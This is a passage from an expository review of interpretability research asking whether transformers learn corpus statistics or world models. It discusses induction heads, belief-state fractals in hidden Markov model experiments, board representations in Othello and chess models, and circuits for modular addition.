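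The paper also claims causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general, because the two strengthened and weakened together. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than near the beginning. Şahin and colleagues found that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying, so the result shows little more than that induction heads copy. Their model, which was trained with little reward for copying, averaged 19.5 per cent on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing". The ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When the examples never contained the right answer, their model did better, averaging 22.1 per cent to the ordinary model's 15.1.

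### The rate at which text repeats itself

One could object that an induction head does store a corpus statistic, namely how often text repeats itself. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they write that the heads can work on very unfamiliar text as long as repeated sequences are still more likely to recur.

The loss gives a reason to expect the head's strength to depend on that rate. Return to Dr Lee and Dr Shah, and suppose that a document which has mentioned one of them uses the same name next time with probability r. If the names are otherwise equally common, the loss is lowest when the score of the name already mentioned exceeds the other by

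log( r / (1 − r) )

This is 2.2 if r is 0.9, but only 0.4 if r is 0.6. At 0.5, the head should have no effect.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that models learn induction heads from repetition in text. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, more repetition led to stronger induction heads. Şahin and colleagues left every repeated pair out of the loss, so copying the earlier successor was wrong in all the remaining cases. As training went on, their model became less likely to repeat passages of natural text, even when the context had just begun to repeat one.

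The objection is therefore probably right about the *strength* of copying. To check whether networks store the rate in the strict sense, researchers could use the same test as for bigram probabilities, with corpora that differ in r. They might find more than one rate, since one of the two induction heads that Wang and colleagues studied mattered more for punctuation and code, and the other for ordinary prose.

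A rate such as 0.9 doesn't specify how to find the earlier A or which token followed it. It also doesn't determine which circuit a network learns, because an ordinary one-layer transformer trained on the same text can't form an induction head, and GPT-2 seems to have another way of finding B.

An induction head gets its bigram information from the text the network is reading. Aoyama and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Edelman and others trained transformers on sequences built from a few symbols. The bigram probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them would not help. The networks learned induction heads that attend to every token that has followed the current one so far. If B has followed A three times and C has followed it once, equal attention to all four gives B a weight of 3/4 and C a weight of 1/4. These weights are bigram frequencies, which the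 network computes afresh for each sequence. The largest Pythia model that Belrose and colleagues tested on artificial bigram text may have done something similar late in training.

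## Hidden states of random processes: tracking what single tokens do not show

An induction head predicts a token that has already appeared in the text after an earlier A. Other predictions depend on something that no single token shows. The choice between "ski" and "beach", for example, depends on the season. To test whether networks track such variables, researchers train them on sequences from random processes whose hidden workings the researchers know exactly.

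### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A *hidden Markov model* generates a sequence by moving at random between a fixed set of states and emitting a token with each move. The probability of each move and token depends only on the current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with the zero-one-random process, which generates a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, over and over.

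| State | Token it emits | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | S1 |
| S1 | 1 | SR |
| SR | 0 or 1, equally likely | S0 |

A reader who sees a single 0 can't tell whether it is the fixed 0 or the random digit. The best the reader can do is to give each state a probability, and the list of these probabilities is the *belief state*. After each new token x, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in j = Σᵢ (old belief in i × probability that i emits x and moves to j) / (probability of x)

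Before the first token, the belief over (S0, S1, SR) is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is 0. S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1, so it contributes 1/3 to S1. SR emits 0 half the time and moves to S0, so it contributes 1/6 to S0. S1 never emits 0. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives a new belief of (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next token is 1, it must have come from S1, so the process is now certainly in SR.

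The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in three contexts: at the start, after "01", and after "10". The belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0). A network that represented only next-token probabilities would represent all three contexts the same way, even though the token after next is certain to be 0 after "01" and could be either 0 or 1 at the start.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from two less predictable processes. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. The belief over the three states depends on the order of the tokens. It is (0.36,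 0.59, 0.05) after "AB" and (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) after "BA".

The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Each new token maps the set of possible points to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Since this happens at every step, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself.

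The transformer had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief from the final activation, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal in detail. The pattern sharpened gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and plotted the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, which shows that regression can't produce the fractal from just any set of points in 64 dimensions.

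A probe might still recover an approximate belief from traces of the last few tokens. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) tests for this in transformers trained on Mess3 and a related process. It reports that the belief is easier to decode from the trained networks than from the last eight tokens or an untrained network.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The belief therefore contains the same information as the next-token probabilities, which the network learns to output anyway.

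The network also makes little use of the directions that draw the fractal best. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, took Shai and colleagues' trained network and moved its activations along the directions that ordinary regression had found, in order to change the belief. The output hardly changed. They trace the problem to the weight that regression gives to each main direction of variation in the activations:

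weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and ordinary regression sets λ to zero. It gives a weight of 0.2 to a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5, but a weight of 10 to a direction that barely varies, with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Raising λ/n to 0.1 leaves the first weight almost unchanged but cuts the second to 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 92 per cent of the regression's squared weights.

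Emneby and colleagues then tried a range of values for λ and chose the one whose directions steered the output best. The mean squared error between the steered output and the output implied by the new belief fell from 0.214 to 0.002. So the network does use something close to the belief, but these directions produce a visibly distorted triangle. One likely reason is that the researchers intervened just before the unembedding, whose scores correspond to the logarithms of probabilities.

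More training doesn't make the beliefs exact either. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten million steps each, and the error of a linear probe for the belief fell steadily. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose and then levelled off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, so it may settle on an arrangement that only approximates them.

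### A process without correlated pairs

The second process tests whether a network represents more than next-token probabilities. Random-random-XOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ, and then repeats. No two tokens are correlated, so all four bigrams are equally common and a bigram table doesn't help predict the next token. Trigrams do help, since "000" occurs twice as often as "001". The process has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

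Shai and colleagues decoded the beliefs from the network and measured the distance between every pair. These distances matched those between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) but those between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore separate contexts with the same next-token prediction. The regression could decode the beliefs only from the activations of all layers together. By the last layer, a network can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

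Shai and colleagues explain the extra information by pointing out that two contexts with the same next-token probabilities may require different predictions a few tokens later. A theorem shows that recurrent networks must keep this information in their running summary to make the best possible predictions. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the case is much less clear for transformers. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it could compute the information only when a prediction depends on it. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token training does not guarantee a belief state at the input to the output layer.

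The data do not force this format. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicts random-random-XOR perfectly, yet its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Training happened to find the linear solution instead. Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the decoded beliefs. Given the Mess3 result, the R² of 0.95 is good evidence that the information is present but weak evidence that the network uses it in that form.

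### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule needs the previous belief to compute the next one, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do instead. A head adds up vectors that each come from one token, so it can correct the starting belief for each token separately:

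belief ≈ π + Σₛ (belief given only token s − π)

Here π is the belief before any tokens, which for Mess3 is 1/3 for each state.

Older tokens matter less, because the process may have changed state since. If x is the probability of moving to a given other state, the correction from a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x at 0.15, this factor is 0.55 one place back, 0.30 two places back and 0.17 three places back. In the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, attention to earlier tokens fell at this predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens the text contained.

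The sum is only an approximation, because under Bayes' rule a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. For example, when x is 0.15 and a state emits its own token with probability 0.6, the sum gives a belief of (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) after "AB", while the exact rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). After attention, the network's activations form a fractal with the shape that the sum predicts, and the MLP then reshapes it to match the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe how the MLP does this. The sum also fits less well when states emit their own tokens with a probability much higher than 0.6.

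If a process changes state often enough that x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and an A one place back becomes evidence against A's state. The corrections must then alternate between positive and negative going back through the text. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that one head will not be enough. Transformers with one head did perform worse on these processes. With two heads, the network used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

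This is some of the best evidence that a statistic of the data can shape a circuit, since the researchers could predict the number of heads from the value of x. It also comes close to a case of storage, because the correlation between tokens in Mess3 fades with distance at the rate 1 − 3x, which one could measure by counting, and the attention weights follow that rate when x changes. Piotrowski and colleagues did not edit the weights to check whether the model's predictions would change accordingly.

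A network can learn the same statistics without this circuit, however. Shai and colleagues mention that recurrent networks also learn to represent the beliefs for these processes, and a recurrent network can update its belief one token at a time.

### Several hidden variables at once

Text has many hidden variables, such as its topic, its tone and who is speaking. A network could represent them jointly, with a probability for every combination, or separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues compared these possibilities in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) by running five small processes side by side. Each token combined one output from each process, which gave 432 different tokens. The network received only each token's number, with no sign that the token had five parts.

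The belief about each process takes two numbers, so five separate beliefs need 10 dimensions. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the joint format would have needed 135 to account for as much. The five beliefs lay in almost perpendicular parts of the activation space. Networks whose residual stream had 480 dimensions, enough to hold the joint belief, gave similar results.

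When the processes are independent, both formats contain the same information and permit the same loss, so the statistics don't determine which one a network uses. Shai and colleagues then made the separate format worse by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token might be random, its evidence about all five processes is in doubt, which links the beliefs, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks' representations nevertheless shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the level of noise. They expanded later if the noise was high, but when each token had a one-in-five chance of being replaced, they stayed close to the separate format. This tendency toward the separate format seems to come from the network and its training rather than from the data. Recurrent networks showed it too, though less consistently as they got wider.

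### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

All of these processes are tiny compared with a language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to readable English using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions from such a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and arranged them in an imaginary ring. While Gemma generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea always added one of the eight directions to its activations. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its neighbours in the ring.

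Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. An ideal observer, which knows the ring and how each direction changes Gemma's word choices, can identify the active direction for 76 per cent of the tokens. A linear probe on the new transformer identified it for 58 per cent, and predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

Most of that score does not depend on the ring. As a control, Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. It reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, evidently by recognising how each direction affects the text. The remaining 0.08 is consistent with the first transformer having also learned which directions follow which. That knowledge cannot help before the first switch in a document, and the two transformers scored the same on that part.

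Jerpelea also looked at how the transformer arranges the eight states. The average activations for each state formed a circle in the right order, but averaging would produce a circle even if the network had no such arrangement. Just after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour in the ring, so averaging pulls neighbouring points together. When Jerpelea used only the text before each document's first switch, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

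A weaker version of the ring was still present. Jerpelea searched for the plane in which the eight averages came closest to forming a circle in ring order, and this circle explained 38 per cent of the differences between them. Eight items can form a ring in 2,520 orders, and the true order fitted better than all the others. In the control transformers, the true order fitted no better than most. The true order is unlikely to have ranked first by luck, but the result comes from one ring and one trained network, and Jerpelea did not intervene on the network.

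The ring may not depend on tracking beliefs. Neighbouring directions follow one another every 20 tokens or so, so the words they favour will tend to occur near each other more often than words favoured by opposite directions. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from co-occurrence counts like these. Training static word vectors on Jerpelea's documents would show how much of the ring such vectors reproduce.

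### Searching models trained on real text

Nobody knows the hidden variables of real text in advance, so a search has to start from shapes in the activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) took a dictionary of 16,384 directions for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and grouped directions lying in similar parts of the space. If a group encodes a belief over three states, the activations it produces should fill a triangle. Levinson selected 13 groups that seemed to fit a triangle or a tetrahedron, the equivalent shape for four states, and three random groups that passed the same screening.

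The main test was whether a position in the triangle predicts the next token better than any single direction in the group does. If it doesn't, the directions may just cover different situations, without any mixture of beliefs. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. This contrast is weak because there were so few random groups. Even if real and random groups were equally likely to pass, there would be a 29 per cent chance that all five passes fell among the real ones. The test also favours the triangle, because a position in it provides two independent numbers and a single direction provides only one.

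Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing towards each corner. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, which overlaps with most of the real groups' scores. One real group scored 0.42 and had also passed the prediction test. Its corners seemed to stand for the third, first and second person. But another model could not reliably recognise the supposed second-person text, so the evidence supports a line between first and third person better than a triangle. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary and says they don't confirm belief states.

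In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown variables by putting sequences from hidden Markov models into the prompts of 12 existing language models. Without further training, the models usually approached the best possible predictions as the prompt got longer. The researchers could decode the true beliefs, and even a noisy version of the fractal, from Qwen-3-1.7B.

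They then patched activations between sequences to see which quantities affect the prediction. They compared several methods a model might use to estimate the next token from the prompt. The most effective was a soft n-gram, which adds separate contributions from each of the last few tokens, with weights the model learns from the prompt. Bigram probabilities were also easy to decode, but changing them had almost no effect when the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, the true belief was decodable too, but even replacing the whole activation did not produce the prediction implied by the new belief.

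Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the answer from a short window of recent tokens instead of updating a belief optimally. This favours the sceptics, because the models would then be using a kind of n-gram statistic, although one estimated from the prompt. But a soft n-gram has much the same form as the sum of separate corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues' transformers used as an approximate belief update. Copying the true belief between sequences also changed Qwen's predictions as expected, so the experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen tracks beliefs.

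### A statistic or an inference

Someone with an infinite corpus from the zero-one-random process could discover by counting that when a text begins with "01", the token after next is always 0. They could find every difference between belief states the same way, without knowing about S0, S1 and SR. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without referring to hidden states, as any summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as that text itself does. Belief states therefore qualify as corpus statistics.

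A network also cannot discover which hidden states produced its data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate exactly the same sequences, so no amount of text could distinguish them. The sequences do fix which contexts lead to the same predictions about the entire future. *Computational Mechanics* proves that grouping contexts by these predictions gives the smallest set of states that still predicts accurately, and that the grouping is unique. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks represent some processes in far fewer dimensions than probabilities over ordinary hidden states would need, using vectors that resemble those of quantum theory. The networks seem to find a compact summary of the predictions, whether or not it matches the mechanism a researcher used to generate the data.

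The network still has to compute the belief each time from the tokens in its context, rather than retrieve it as a stored statistic. There are 59,049 ten-token sequences of A, B and C, each with its own belief. Piotrowski and colleagues' transformers produce such beliefs from one vector per token, a decay rate (which may be stored) and an MLP, and the same procedure works for sequences that never occurred in training. This is inference in the ordinary statistical sense, since it goes from observed tokens to probabilities for something unobserved. So a belief state can be both a function of the data's distribution and something the network infers from context, using a procedure learned in training.

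The distribution determines the ideal beliefs but only constrains how a network represents them. Goldstein's hand-built transformer and the choice between joint and separate beliefs both show that several formats are possible. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that analysing the ideal learner does not predict how a network generalises to unseen sequences. It suggests that this depends on whether the network places similar states close together, which depends on architecture as well as data. The network's size also limits the format. In a game like Othello, as Shai and colleagues note, the belief states are the board positions. Storing a separate probability for each would take more dimensions than any residual stream has.

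## Othello: the board inside a model trained only on moves

In Othello, the moves played so far fully determine the board, so an ideal observer is never uncertain about it. A network tracking the game would only need to record what is on each of the 64 squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a record in a transformer trained only on lists of moves. They wanted to know whether networks memorise "surface statistics" or represent the process that generates their data. Much of the later debate has used the same terms.

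In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but not who owns them, because a disc can change colour many times.

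Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

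"Emergent World Representations" tested for memorisation by removing every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which cut away a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. This rules out recall of whole games, which was already unlikely because there are more than 200 million ways to play the first eleven moves. The model could still have been using a collection of partial rules that work in any game.

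### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe did not do well on the untrained network, which suggests that it was reading the board from the trained network rather than computing it from the moves.

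To test whether the model used the board information that the probe had found, the researchers changed one square at a time. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black, and repeated this from the middle layers upwards. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they compared those with the model's top ten predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a board, so the model could not have memorized which moves usually follow it.

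### Mine and yours

The linear probe's failure suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated format. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the labels. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

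A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let colour be 1 for black and −1 for white, let owner be 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let turn be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can't multiply two numbers from the activations, so if the network represents owner and turn, a linear probe can recover the owner but not the colour. A two-layer probe can recover both.

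The simpler format also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

They also worked out part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used. After that layer's attention step, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and changing that information alters its predictions.

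### Many local rules

A conventional Othello program updates the board after each move, up to 60 times a game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and no layer can use its own output from an earlier move when processing the current move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by the forum users jylin04 and JackS with two colleagues, proposes that the model instead combines many rules about small parts of the board.

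One rule found in the model applies when a player has moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are full. It shifts the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a new disc at the end of a row tends to capture its neighbours. If B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, the estimate is wrong and later layers have to correct it.

The researchers also listed the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when the board contained one of a few arrangements permitting a particular move. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75 per cent of the arrangements. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which may help because corner moves are impossible at the start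 of a game and more likely later. The model could use this statistic without tracking the board.

The researchers could not rule out that the model also learned one compact algorithm. One reader pointed out in a comment that even a compact program would look like many unrelated local checks if a machine ran all the checks at once. On this view, the better test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. "Check each line from each empty square" would qualify, even if the network used different neurons for each square.

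Nanda and colleagues found separate evidence that the board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This was often true even when they checked only the squares that make those moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler cues could be enough to predict them. But editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

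### Valid moves from an incoherent map

A model can make legal moves almost all the time without having any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of board states.

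Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Suppose the first column has room for one more disc on one board and two on another. One more disc there is legal on both boards, so the difference appears only with a second disc. A model that tracks the board should accept the two-disc continuation only on the second board. It should also accept the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

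The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100 per cent of the models' next turns were valid, their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map reconstructed from their output included impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist, and the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The study reports that Othello models can also do well on standard tests while failing these stricter ones.

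The tests count a move as accepted if the model gives it more than some small probability. This standard is questionable for a model trained on expert games, because experts avoid many legal moves. A model that gives a legal blunder almost no probability may be predicting its data correctly.

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a trained model carries over to a new task. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each Othello board, fine-tuned the model on a small sample of these labels, and looked at its answers for other move sequences. If the model relied on the board, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. But it tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same set of legal next moves.

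The fine-tuning results don't contradict the editing experiments. The original training rewarded predictions of legal moves, so information about legal moves may be the easiest to reuse. Fine-tuning shows which information the model uses for a new task with little data, but not how it originally found the legal moves.

The same study trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described them varied with the sample of solar systems. But the simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed an ellipse, which Kepler's geometric rules describe without using force. Training on this data therefore did little to favor Newton's law over a method that only predicts orbits.

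### Forcing chess models into mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used several methods to train 24 transformers on random or skilled chess games, then searched for mistakes by playing against them. The opponent they played against the models always made legal moves. Its strongest strategy was to choose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

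A model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but one opponent forced it into an error in 97.2 per cent of games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing against the same opponent in about 38 per cent of games. When each side's first 30 moves were random, its failure rate rose to 86.4 per cent. Skilled players rarely reach such positions, so the model seems to have learned rules that work mainly in games like those it was trained on.

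These results show that none of the models follows the rules in every board position, but not that errors are common in normal play. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the mistake in about half of the games was predicting wrongly that the game was over. Many models also became unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence against an abstract board representation, but the main models learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach. With a different transformer design, some models could continue playing legally beyond 150 moves.

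Their probe results challenge the Othello findings more directly. Choosing moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible was a weak strategy. They also trained some models to predict the board and the next move together. Probes on several of these models were almost perfect, but the models were barely better at following the rules.

Millière and Buckner argue that a network that represents something should also be able to *misrepresent* it, with corresponding effects on its behaviour. If a chess model mistakes a bishop for a rook, it should move the piece like a rook, so its illegal moves should be legal on the mistaken board. But when the jointly trained model of human games made illegal moves under the probe-based attack, only 2.3 per cent of them were legal on the board the probe decoded. The decoded board usually contained enough correct information to rule out the move the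 model made.

This is good evidence that the network didn't fully use the decoded board, but not that it used no board at all. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, by which point the network may have finished using the board. They also labeled pieces as black or white rather than as "mine" or "yours". They did not edit the decoded squares, so their study has no direct equivalent of the Othello interventions.

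### Which claims survive

In 2025, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original Othello study, proposed criteria for whether a network contains a world model. A simple function of the network's activations must give a simple description of the world, and further conditions exclude trivial cases. The table applies these criteria to the Othello model trained on random games.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from Othello |
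|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function of the input gives the same description | Met for who owns each disc, but not for which squares are empty |
| Emergent | No equally simple function of the output gives it | Probably met, since different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | Changing it changes some aspect of the output as predicted | Met by the editing experiments |
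| Causally complete | It determines the whole output | Doubtful, because the model often finds late legal moves before the board |

Empty squares fail the first condition because a weighted sum of the input tokens can identify them. Finding them inside the network is therefore weak evidence of what training achieved. Which player owns a square depends on the order of moves and on every later capture, so finding ownership inside the network is more impressive.

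The evidence still supports the claim that Othello-GPT learns a representation of the board and uses it, but not the claim that the board fully explains its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the network also uses brittle rules, and describe an approximate match as evidence for a world model that only partly explains behaviour. For the chess models, there is strong evidence that a probe can decode the board but little evidence that the models rely on it.

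These criteria test a network's internal workings, while the taxi-route tests examine its behaviour, so a model can pass either kind of test and fail the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. A network could also use a mostly accurate board and still fail a test that requires every continuation to be right.

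### What the moves determine

When the training games consist of random legal moves, the data determine the ideal output, which gives every legal move the same probability. If eight moves are legal, each should have a probability of 1/8, and the lowest possible average loss is log 8, or about 2.08. A network that achieves this loss must distinguish positions with different legal moves, but it doesn't need to distinguish boards with the same legal moves. As with belief states, a transformer can wait to compute the differences between such boards until a prediction depends on them.

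Training on these data also does little to correct errors that occur only in rare positions. Suppose a faulty rule gives 10 per cent of the probability to an illegal move in one position out of 10,000. The loss in that position rises by 0.105, but the average loss rises by only about 0.00001. A set of local rules that fails in rare positions can therefore have almost the same loss as an exact algorithm. This is why an opponent that searches for those positions can succeed against a model with an excellent average score.

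Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Hazineh and colleagues in which deeper Othello models used their board representation to choose moves, but shallow ones did not. They suggest that networks rely on shortcuts until these stop improving their predictions, and that a board representation becomes useful after that.

The kind of games matters too. Li and colleagues edited the model's representation of each square in turn to see which squares affected a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, as expected if it had learned some strategy. Its board was also harder to decode, although that could be because it was trained on far fewer games.

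Othello's symmetry may explain why the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that represents ownership can use each rule for either player, while one that represents colour would need separate versions for black and white. Symmetry therefore favours the ownership format but doesn't require it. Researchers could test this explanation by training networks on a variant in which black and white capture discs differently. If symmetry produces the format, a linear probe should read colour more easily in these networks than in ones trained on standard Othello.

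## Modular addition: different circuits from the same data

Addition modulo a prime number is a small enough problem to write out in full, unlike Othello, which has too many possible games to train a network on all of them. With the prime 59, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, each with one right answer. Researchers can train many networks on the same sums until the networks make no mistakes, then check whether they all contain the same circuit.

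To add modulo a number, divide the ordinary sum by that number and keep the remainder. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The answer depends on both inputs together, so counting how often one input occurs with each answer does not help to predict it. In the complete table, each first number occurs exactly once with each answer, and so does each second number.

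### The clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed how a small transformer trained on modular addition worked. The model placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, much as people work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the *clock* algorithm. The circle resembles the circle of months, but it can't come from pair counts, which are all equal here.

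Modulo 5, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The network adds them in three steps:

1. The embedding turns 3 into (cos 216°, sin 216°), or (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 into (0.31, −0.95).
2. The network combines the two points with the school formulas cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The result is (−0.81, 0.59), which is at 144 degrees.
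3. Each possible answer gets a score, the dot product of this result with the answer's own point. The answer 2, at 144 degrees, scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

The second step multiplies numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The numbers can also go around the circle in a different order. If each number is placed 144 degrees past the one before it, the order is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, and the same three steps still work. Trained networks usually use several such circles at once. The complete table doesn't favor any of them, because doubling every number in it leaves every sum correct (3 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which circles a network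 adopts. So two networks trained on the same data can both use the clock but with different circles.

It is also unclear why training finds circles at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that although a circle can solve the problem, training does not have to find it. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one circle, although the networks that solve the task are far larger.

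### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight, which removes the usual way of multiplying them. Both kinds learned to represent the numbers as points on circles and answered every sum correctly.

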